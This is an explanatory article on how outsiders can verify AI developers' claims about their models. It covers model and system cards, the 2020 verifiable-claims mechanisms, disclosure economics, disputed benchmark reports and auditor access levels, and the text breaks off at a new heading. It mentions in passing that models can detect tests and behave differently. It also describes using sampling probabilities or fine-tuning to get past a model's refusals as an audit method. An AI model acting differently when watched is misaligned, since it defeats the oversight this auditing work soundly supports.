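# Checking what AI developers say about their models: mechanisms for verifiable claims and the limits of self-reported documentation

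## What a verifiable claim is, and the mechanisms proposed in 2020

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish documents describing how they trained the models, which tests they ran, what dangers they looked for and what safeguards they added. Customers, regulators and researchers rely on these documents but have only the company's word for most of the contents. Verifying a developer's claim means giving someone outside the company good grounds to accept or reject it. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed many ways to do this, several of them borrowed from financial auditing, aviation safety and computer security.

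### What a trained model is

The kind of model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A computer sets the weights during training. It runs many examples through the program and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. For a language model, the examples are mostly passages of text, and the desired output is the next word or part of a word.

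In conventional software, a reader can often find the rule behind a decision, such as a line of code that rejects loan applicants below a certain income. A trained model has no such line. Its code describes arithmetic that is much the same whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Its training data don't show which patterns the weights absorbed or how those patterns will combine on an untried input. Someone with both the code and the data still has to run the model or study its weights to learn what it does, and running it shows only how it behaves on the inputs tested.

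### The documents developers write

Standard forms for documenting machine learning began with datasets, the collections of examples that models learn from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet, as every electronic component does. The people who assemble a dataset answer seven groups of questions: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. What companies were willing to write down helped shape these questions. Product teams at technology companies tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other groups. After hearing from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance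 with factual ones. Gebru and colleagues state that they do not intend a datasheet to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever releases a trained model attach a record of one to two pages, called a model card. The card has nine sections: basic details, intended use, the factors that may change performance, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper recommended breaking results down by group and by condition, because an average can hide a serious failure. For example, Gebru and colleagues cite three commercial programs that classified people by gender and were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a smile detector showed that when the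 detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups.

Models usually reach the public inside a product, with filters, instructions and monitoring around them. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and it covers parts of that product as well as the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a description of the weights alone would not distinguish them. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

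These documents are now much longer than two pages. According to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), the card for the next version, 5.2, has sections on training, biological threats, cyberattack, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model processes), and a report by METR, an outside group that tests models.

The developer remains the author of a system card even when outsiders contribute to it. Anthropic (2026) also summarizes its system cards in tables on its Transparency Hub website, so the developer writes the summary too. System cards can also contain mistakes. Two days after publishing its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic listed corrections to some charts that had the wrong model's name and to text that gave the wrong setting for the best score on one test. Listing the corrections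 was good practice, but a reader with only the document could hardly have caught the wrong setting.

Developers don't agree on what model documentation should include. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found large differences in scope and depth. Across a wider set of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often appeared less than half the time. These counts don't show whether the information in the model cards is true.

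### The complaint about principles

In the late 2010s, companies mostly answered public worry about AI with statements of ethics. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) criticised these principles, which more than 80 organisations had published by then, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argued that the principles were non-binding and often did not translate into definite action. People outside a company also had little means of telling whether it kept to its principles, and so could not hold it to account when it did not. The paper drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind its safety publicity, rather than the publicity itself.

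The report appeared in April 2020 and has 59 authors. The first author is Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier. In *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, the announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, another lead author, Haydn Belfield, spoke of a "crisis of trust". He said that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly, but that it had been unclear what they could concretely do.

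That is a generous starting point, perhaps partly because staff of OpenAI, Google and Intel wrote the report with academics and think-tank researchers. The company staff knew from the inside how development works, and their employers' claims were among those that needed checking. The report is strongest as a set of tools for developers that want to prove their claims, and is less useful for checking developers that don't.

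### What makes a claim verifiable

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements" whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. A claim must therefore be precise enough that some finding would show it to be false, and relevant evidence must exist. Other people must be able to examine that evidence if the claim is to be useful to anyone but its maker.

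Many statements by developers fall short of being verifiable. The report's examples of typical claims include a company saying that it will follow its specified data-usage rules, that the cloud services it runs on are secure, and that it will broadly act in line with society's interests. An auditor can check the first claim by comparing the written rules with a log of who used which data. Nobody can test the second until the company specifies whom the services are secure against. No finding would oblige the company to admit that it had failed to act in line with society's interests.

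Suppose a developer announces that its model is safe for teenagers. Nobody can refute a claim that vague. The developer could instead write that version 3 of the model, with its filters on, gave no harmful advice in response to 5,000 test questions drawn at random from a published collection, and attach the marking rules. Anyone with access to version 3 could then repeat the test. Even so, a perfect score would not prove that the model never gives harmful advice. If the model gives harmful advice at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 5,000, that chance stays above 5% for every p below about 0.0006. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure roughly once in 1,700 questions, which would mean a great many failures for a product with millions of users. This calculation also applies only to questions like those in the collection.

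This is a looser sense of "verify" than the one in computer science, where formal verification means seeking a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The result is certain as long as the assumptions hold, and engineers have used the method for decades on safety-critical software. Brundage and colleagues explain why it did not carry over to trained models. Someone must first write the desired behaviour as a mathematical property, and nobody knows how to do this for most behaviour that matters. Some systems are hard to describe as mathematical objects at all, and real models were too large for the available techniques. A model may also behave differently in the field than it did in testing.

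Pointwise robustness, one of the properties researchers have managed to formalise, illustrates how little such a proof covers. A classifier f is robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within some small distance ε of x. Proving this for one photograph of a stop sign shows that tiny alterations to that photograph won't change its classification, but not that the classifier will recognise the same sign in the rain. The report describes work of this type as far from sufficient for something like a self-driving car.

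Formal tools worked better on the ordinary software around a model. Researchers ran one on the code of YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images, and found memory errors, including a missing check that could let the program load wrong but plausible-looking weights.

Even a mathematically proven claim can mislead people who misunderstand its wording. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, achieved by adding controlled noise to results drawn from a dataset. In its original form, it limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Someone who hears that a system "protects your privacy" may expect that nobody can learn anything new about them from the data, which differential privacy does not guarantee. Anyone checking a claim has to consider how readers will interpret it as well as what the evidence supports.

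Brundage and colleagues took the Claims, Arguments, Evidence method from safety engineering. It requires developers to explain why each piece of evidence supports a claim.

### The ten mechanisms

The report treats an AI system as software that runs on hardware under the direction of people in an institution, so it groups its proposals into software, hardware and institutional mechanisms. Each proposal addresses a specific gap that kept outsiders from assessing developers' claims.

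| Group | Mechanism | Gap in 2020 | Recommended step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | Outsiders could not see into the development process, so they could not check claims about it | A task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutional | Red team exercises, in which a team plays the attacker | Developers struggled to foresee weaknesses that malicious users might exploit | Developers run exercises and share methods and tools |
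| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties, paid to people who report faults | Outsiders had little incentive and no formal channel to look for problems | Developers pilot bounty schemes |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers seldom published failures, because one that did so alone bore the cost | Developers share more, partly through common databases |
| Software | Audit trails | Systems lacked a traceable log of the steps in their design, development and operation | Standards bodies set requirements for safety-critical uses |
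| Software | Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs | Models made predictions without visible reasons, and researchers disagreed about what "interpretable" means | Developers and funders support research aimed at auditing and risk assessment |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Techniques existed, but standards for judging them did not, and typical developers lacked the skills | Developers build and share tools measured against common standards |
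| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning | Ordinary chips offered protected areas for sensitive data; specialised AI chips did not | Industry and academia develop security features for AI chips |
| Hardware | High-precision measurement of computing power | Without a standard measure, nobody could readily compare or check reported figures | One or more laboratories account for a single project in great detail |
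| Hardware | Computing power for academics | University researchers lacked the machines to test industry's claims | Governments fund much more of it |

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" acknowledges that its list of mechanisms is uneven. Its authors concentrated on mechanisms in which they had expertise, and they were uncertain which claims most needed verifying. The recommendations are also modest. The one on auditing asks only for a task force, because there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems and the work would need funding.

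Few of the ten mechanisms accomplish much on their own. An audit trail is useful only if someone has the right to read it. Funding for academic computing gives researchers the computing capacity to run a large model, but does not oblige any company to provide one. Auditing depends most on the other mechanisms and also gives them much of their value. Brundage and colleagues call it a "meta-mechanism" because an auditor can judge the quality of a company's other efforts, such as its red teaming.

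### Limits the authors stated

The authors note that the report's subtitle refers to "supporting" verifiable claims, not "ensuring" them. Some important claims cannot be verified at all. Among those that can, narrow claims, such as a model's score on one safety test, are easier to check than general ones, such as the claim that the model is safe, but the public cares about the general ones.

This seems the most serious limit, because a developer can exploit it without lying. The developer can publish many narrow claims that are all true and checkable, and leave readers to infer a broad claim that no evidence supports.

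A claim that can be checked may still go unchecked. Consumers often use products that conflict with their stated values, out of convenience or habit, and the authors thought it wrong to put the burden of checking on consumers anyway. Showing that a developer's claim is false also doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the people a system harms often lack the political power to resist it.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues held that verification could not replace law. They expected that regulation would be needed to make developers produce evidence for important claims, and to restrict the use of AI where the means of ensuring responsible development were too weak. They thought private auditing should only complement government regulation.

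### Candour and knowledge

Whether anyone can rely on a developer's account of its model depends on whether the developer honestly reports what it knows and whether it understands what its model does. An honest developer can still publish incorrect documents if it misunderstands its model, though discussions of trust in AI companies tend to focus on honesty.

AI developers can mislead the public by omission as easily as by false statements. Brundage and colleagues observed that AI organisations have an incentive to report mainly good outcomes, which gives the public a skewed picture of the risks. Even when a company publishes some of its failures, outsiders cannot tell whether the list is complete. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in the model cards they had proposed. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and thought it unlikely that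 cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, "whether intended or unintended".

Developers can mislead people unintentionally when they don't know about a fault in their own model, as one of the paper's examples illustrates. Perspective API is a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Some users found that the first version of its model performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", though a later version did much better. If a developer had tested the first version only on comments in general and published the overall accuracy, the published figure would have been true, but the developer would have missed the fault.

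Logs, measured computing power and access to internal records mainly address failures of candour, since they let an outsider compare what a company wrote with its internal files. Red teams, bounties and interpretability research mainly address failures of knowledge, because they can find behaviour that the company has not noticed. An audit may address either, depending on what the auditor does. An auditor who only compares a system card with the company's internal test results will miss a faulty test that the company reported accurately. Running only new tests on the model may reveal the fault, but not whether the company already knew of it.

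### The order of a check

Checking a claim involves several tasks, which have a rough order because the result of each limits what the later ones can establish.

1. Read the claim. The checker works out which version of the model it covers, under what conditions, and what finding would show it to be false. If no finding would, the developer has to restate the claim before anyone can test it.
2. Obtain access. Sending questions to a model and reading the answers may be enough to test a claim about its answers. A claim about how the company trained the model calls for data, records and conversations with staff.
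3. Examine behaviour and internals. The checker runs tests, including some that the developer did not choose, and where access allows looks at the weights and at the calculations inside the model as it works.
4. Confirm the model's identity. Test results are worth little to the public if the company gave the auditor one model and its customers another, or changed the model afterwards.
5. Check training and computing power. Claims about what a company trained, on what data and at what scale concern past events, which tests of the finished model may not reveal. Records of computing power can point to work that the company left out.
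6. Draw in outsiders. A small team with a few weeks will miss things. Bounties, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up bring in people who use the model daily or who saw it being built.
7. Secure the auditor's independence. The person who chooses the auditor, pays the bill or can hold back the findings has influence over all the earlier work. Although it stands last here, a careful auditor will get these terms in writing before starting.

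## What a developer's own documents can establish

A checker starts with the developer's document, before seeing the model or meeting anyone at the company. The checker breaks down the document's conclusion to identify what supports it. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have a method for this that also works well for system cards.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A company that wants to operate something dangerous often has to give its regulator an assurance case, a documented body of evidence with a structured argument that the thing is safe enough. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which Brundage and colleagues took from safety engineering, is a widely used method for writing these cases. A claim is an assertion put forward for others to accept. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as test results, design documents or experience with earlier versions. An argument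 is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and it may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. A sub-claim is a claim that supports an argument, and an assumption is a claim made without justification. Applying CAE to a developer's own document is useful mainly for finding its assumptions.

Here is an invented passage from the system card of an invented model, Heron 2:

> Before release, we asked Heron 2, the model now on sale, 600 questions about making biological weapons, and it gave useful help on none of them. We trained it with about 10²⁶ operations, on data from which we had removed research on dangerous pathogens. We use no other model of similar ability inside the company. We therefore judge that our models do not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack.

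The last sentence is the main claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a score on a test, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. "None of 600" is descriptive and "do not meaningfully increase the risk" is normative. To get from one to the other, a reader has to accept five sub-claims:

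- (a) The model on sale is the one that the developer tested.
- (b) The developer ran the tests as described.
- (c) The results show what the model can and will do.
- (d) Training used 10²⁶ operations and left out the data named.
- (e) No other model of similar ability is in use inside the company.

The developer justifies none of these, so in CAE terms all five are assumptions. It never states (c), although the whole conclusion depends on it. If a reader thinks each sub-claim is 90% likely to be true, and the five are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But a developer that is careless or dishonest about one is more likely to be so about the others, so the figure is somewhere between 59% and 90%. That is well below the confidence expressed in the card's last sentence.

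### What the passage supports on its own

The passage gives only a name to establish (a), whether customers get the model that the developer tested. A name can cover several sets of weights, and the same weights can behave differently with different filters, instructions, tools or time allowed for reasoning. A better card would give an exact version identifier and those settings, so that an outsider could repeat a test on the public model. A large difference in the results would show that something had changed, but similar results would not prove that the two models were the same.

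A reader can judge (b), the conduct of the tests, only from what the document describes. The Heron 2 passage omits where the questions came from, how many times the model tried each one, whether the filters were on, and who decided what counted as useful help. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, found real cards hard to compare for similar reasons. Companies often run different tests, and even on the same test they may use different versions, tools or settings. Developers also have a good reason to keep questions about biological weapons secret, since publishing them could help an attacker. When the questions are secret, the public can't repeat the test from the document, however detailed it is, so someone with access has to do it for them.

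Sub-claim (c) could be false even if everything in the card were true. With no useful answers in 600, the true rate on similar questions could still be about 0.5%, by the same calculation as for the 5,000 questions about advice to teenagers. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a user may get the answer by rewording the request or retraining the model. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Even an honest developer may not know whether (c) is true, so a more candid document would not settle it.

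A reader can ask whether the training claim (d) contradicts the company's other statements, and whether 10²⁶ operations is plausible for a model of that ability and cost. The exclusion of data is harder to assess, because all the evidence is in the company's records and "removed" could mean that staff deleted a list of journals or that an automatic filter caught most of the relevant papers and missed the rest.

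The document gives least support to (e), because (e) claims that something does not exist and the reader cannot look in any of the places where it might be. The phrase "in use" is also imprecise, since the writer may not have counted a model still in training or one that only a research team uses. Recent reporting gives some reason to question the claim. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report of 24 November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models are safe to release. Safeguards may also differ inside the company. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) interviewed two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who said that in many cases companies had not deployed internal safeguards. Both accounts rest on what people told journalists, and neither shows that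 any particular system card is false. They do show that a company may be running a more capable model internally than any it sells.

### When an unchecked report deserves belief

Since around 1980, economists have studied how informed people report to less informed people, and their models help readers decide how much of a system card to believe.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report without being able to check it. In the model, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The report becomes more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

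Suppose, for example, that a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants precautions equal to the danger, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the precautions taken and those it wants. The developer can't credibly report the exact number, because the regulator knows the developer would understate it. But the developer can credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The regulator then sets precautions at the middle of the reported interval, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Developers with safer models prefer to report "below 0.7", and those with more dangerous models prefer "above 0.7". With this gap in interests, a report that divides the range into three or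 more intervals wouldn't be credible. If the developer wants precautions at least 0.25 lower than the regulator does, the regulator can learn nothing from what the developer says.

Vague phrases like "low risk" in a system card closely resemble these intervals. Readers would have no more reason to believe a more exact statement if nobody could check it.

The result is different if the developer can hide information but not falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to work that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose that every developer has run the same danger test, scored from 0 (safest) to 100 with all scores equally likely, and that any published score must be true. If nobody publishes, readers assume every developer has the average score of 50. Developers that scored below 50 then do better by publishing. The average among those still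 silent is now 75, so the ones between 50 and 75 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish. *False Modesty* explains that firms in this situation have to disclose even mediocre or bad news to avoid the impression that they have something worse.

A gap in a system card may have an innocent explanation. The unravelling argument implies that developers would publish without being forced to, and that readers could treat any gap as an admission of bad news, but it assumes readers know the developer has the information. Dye showed in 1985 that silence is ambiguous when they don't know this, because a manager who stays silent "may not have news", in the words of *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University. A developer may also stay silent because disclosure is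 costly.

The effect is large. Keep the same scores, but let only a share q of developers have run the test, with readers unable to tell which. A developer that knows its score publishes if the score is better than what readers assume about the silent ones. The cut-off t therefore equals the average score among all silent developers, which gives

q t² − 2t + 1 = 0, so t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q,

with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If q is one half, t is about 0.59. Developers that scored worse than 59 stay silent, and readers treat all of them as if they had scored 59. Among the silent, about 29% are hiding a bad result and the others never ran the test. Even if nine developers in ten have run it, everyone who scored worse than about 76 can still hide.

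This applies to (e) and to the safety tests a card leaves out. A developer that reports nothing about its model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, may have found something alarming or may never have looked. Being able to say it never looked also gives a developer a reason not to look. It is therefore useful to ask whether the developer ran the test at all. The answer is yes or no, and many employees could contradict a false one.

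Even those with the best results sometimes don't disclose them. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study of restaurant hygiene ratings in which the top-rated restaurants did not disclose their ratings, while fairly good ones did, to stand out from those below them. A well-known AI developer might likewise feel no need to prove itself, but it seems unwise to give that explanation much weight when a weapons-related test is missing.

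### What a lie costs

Developers can falsify what they publish, so the unravelling argument applies only where something deters them from lying. Suppose a false statement in a system card is worth $50 million to a company, perhaps because it wins a contract or avoids a delay. If the fine is $1 million and the company has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $100,000, and the company gains $49.9 million on average by lying. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would gain $49 million. More auditing therefore can't make this fine a deterrent as long as the company keeps what it gained.

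In general the lie pays if

gain > p × (fine + other losses),

where p is the chance of detection. At a 10% chance, the fine and other losses together would have to exceed $500 million. At 50%, $100 million would be enough. If discovery also cancels the gain, say because the customer withdraws, the company expects 50 − 51p million dollars. With the $1 million fine, that is still positive unless the chance of detection is above 98%.

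The example leaves out the loss of reputation, which could be far larger than any fine for a company about to sell shares. It also assumes that the company weighs only gains and losses, while most staff would presumably refuse to write something they knew to be false. But the formula is still useful for ranking statements by how much trust they deserve. Thousands of people can repeat a mathematics test on a public model within a day, so p is close to one and a false score would help the company only briefly. For the claims about training data and internal models in (d) and (e), p may be very small, so those claims deserve less trust than the same company's mathematics score.

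A developer's admissions of failure are generally more credible than its favorable claims, because a company seldom gains by inventing a failure. It may, however, publish a few minor failures to look candid.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what companies publish. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, its risks and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their main models when asked, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest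 their scores, and this process raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, at 14, and IBM highest, at 95.

The drop from 58 is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became in a year, because the indicators and the set of companies also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones and only nine are unchanged. Many of the new ones are deliberately stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained for. The four companies added in 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored 32 or less, and without them the average would be about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the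 team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, and a company that doesn't submit one loses the chance to disclose new information in it.

But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the number of operations used to train its model (6 × 10²³), the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it reported none of these, although it still had the third-highest score.

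The details matter more than the average for anyone reading a card, and several bear on the Heron 2 example:

| Sub-claim | What Wan and colleagues found among 13 companies |
|---|---|
| (a) Same model | Six had no published protocol for naming and retiring versions |
| (b) Tests as described | Twelve published results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them |
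| (c) Results show ability | None adequately disclosed how far training data overlapped with test data |
| (d) Training | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in the final training run |

The finding on overlap undermines the numbers that companies advertise most. A model that was trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers, and without a measure of the overlap, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation. The silence of all 13 companies is an example of Dye's problem, because it doesn't show whether they measured the overlap or never tried to.

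Companies also tell the public more about what their models can do than about the harm they might cause. Only four of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's risk tests. For the other nine, the risk documentation that a checker would start from was missing or incomplete. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities because high scores help sell a model, while risk results may help someone sue.

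The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers take on some of a model's risk when they build on it, and they can ask for details before they sign. They seem to get answers, which suggests that companies often choose secrecy but disclose more when buyers insist. Wan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wide range of scores.

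A high score doesn't mean that the disclosures are true. The index awards points for publishing information, and it was compiled without inspecting any developer's data centres or training records. IBM, which scored 95 in the latest edition (December 2025), has published much more information to check than low-scoring developers have.

### Reports that outsiders contradicted

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick just behind Google's best model, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but users noticed that the version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have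 made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When the site ranked the released version, it came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Sub-claim (a) was false in the sense that mattered to anyone choosing a model, although the word "Experimental" in the name of Meta's entry gave careful readers a hint. Meta denied inflating its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

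*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch, which nobody could have known from Meta's announcement. It also found that LMArena let a few favoured companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Picking the best of many results raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 such variants and normally distributed random error, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they disclosed this and drew on records of two million comparisons.

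OpenAI's o3 model is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, published its own results for the released model on 18 April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the score was lower than OpenAI's, and BusinessGhana, in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, gave it as about 10%. Epoch AI had used a different set of problems, so the two scores were not strictly comparable. The released o3 was also a different model from the one announced in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier model on reasoning puzzles, said that every released version used less computing power than that model, and an OpenAI employee said that the company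 had tuned the product for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI's original figure may well have been accurate for the model it tested in December, but people read it as describing a product that did not yet exist. The released o3 again did much worse than the preview when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on the foundation's own puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concludes that results from unpublished models call for caution. OpenAI had also paid for the FrontierMath test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, and concedes that Epoch AI had not been clear enough about the relationship. Epoch AI still published the lower figure three months later.

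In September 2026, figures in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed within hours, as Forlini found by comparing archived copies. The hallucination rate, the share of answers containing invented facts, was 4.2% at first, 2% in a copy from about three hours later, and then 4.2% again. The score for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 on a hard mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, but the scores of two Anthropic models on a healthcare test rose.

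OpenAI replied that most tests vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and set-up, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the performance users would get. An engineer at another company found late changes unsurprising for the same reason. That explanation may be right, and nothing in Forlini's account proves that OpenAI intended to mislead, but a rate that halves and then doubles again is hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card, where readers would look for an explanation, had "barely any details" about the hallucination test and didn't give the number of questions. Readers therefore could not assess sub-claim (b) from the documents.

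The same launch shows how much the set-up can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation measured Astra at 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 test with a particularly powerful set of supporting tools, and at 63% with the standard set. Both are independent measurements, but each alone would give a reader a very different idea of the model.

### Holding a developer to what it published

A defender of self-reporting can point out that all three disputes began with something the company had published. If Meta had not advertised a score for Maverick, nobody would have asked which version of the model earned it. Epoch AI's result for o3 was news because OpenAI had announced a higher one. Outsiders can test a published statement, employees can contradict it, and regulators can enforce any legal duties attached to it. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a flawed system card to none. But the benefit depends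 on whether someone outside the company can make a comparison, which was easy for test scores and would be very hard for (d) and (e), and on whether the company leaves the statement published and unchanged.

Developers often change their safety commitments without clearly telling readers what changed. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. He followed 710 commitments across twelve revisions and compared the changes with each company's own account of them. In 64% of cases where a commitment changed materially, the company did not disclose both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If a vague mention of the general topic counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. Three quarters of the changes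 weakened or removed a commitment. On the stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

These figures need some caution. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the codes, but no second person coded the documents independently. His corrections mostly made the companies look better, which suggests he wasn't favouring his own hypothesis. A weakened commitment also isn't always worse, since a company may drop a test that turned out to be useless.

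Some of the practices he recorded would keep even an attentive reader from verifying what had changed. In nine cases a company changed a document but kept the same address or version label, so two people could hold different texts with the same name. xAI published no account of its four revisions. Anthropic published a list of changes for one of its compliance documents but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers could not check the list.

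Developers can make every change to a document visible with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy, as Anthropic has done for each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of those revisions and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all visible in the marked-up copy. The company's written summaries omitted or only vaguely described two of them. When a developer doesn't publish a marked-up copy, a checker should save the document on the day of publication and compare it with later versions. Archived pages made this comparison possible in the Astra case.

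## Choosing how much access an auditor gets

A checker who has read a system card closely and saved a copy has done most of what an outsider can do alone. The next step is to ask the company for access to its model, records, or staff. The access the company grants determines which claims the checker can test.

### What each type of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into types, using terms from software testing and some of its own.

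An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. The auditor can run sets of test questions, try by hand to talk the model out of refusals, and use a program to search for wordings that get around them. An auditor of Heron 2, the invented model whose system card reported no useful help on 600 questions about biological weapons, could repeat those questions and then ask 600 different ones.

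Grey-box access also gives the auditor some of the numbers inside the system, most commonly the model's sampling probabilities. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. A black-box auditor sees only the piece chosen. Suppose Heron 2 opens its reply to a question with "I can't" 98% of the time and with "First" 2% of the time. An auditor who can see these probabilities can change the question slightly, check whether the 2% rises to 3%, and keep the changes that raise it. A black-box auditor would see mostly refusals and learn almost nothing from each.

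White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which measure how much a small change in one of these numbers would change the output. The auditor can use the gradients to calculate which change to the input would do most to produce a harmful answer, whereas a black-box auditor has to guess. White-box access also lets the auditor alter the activations directly, study what they represent, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Fine-tuning is very important for checking a claim like Heron 2's, because a little extra training may remove the model's refusals and show what it could already do.

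Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any of these procedures on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers what a full copy of the weights would not contain, such as training data, code, internal test results, records of decisions, and conversations with staff. An auditor needs it to find out whether Heron 2's developer removed the pathogen research, or which other models the company runs. A company can combine it with any of the other types, so an auditor may read hundreds of confidential pages and still have no more access to the model than a customer has.

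### The case against relying on black-box access

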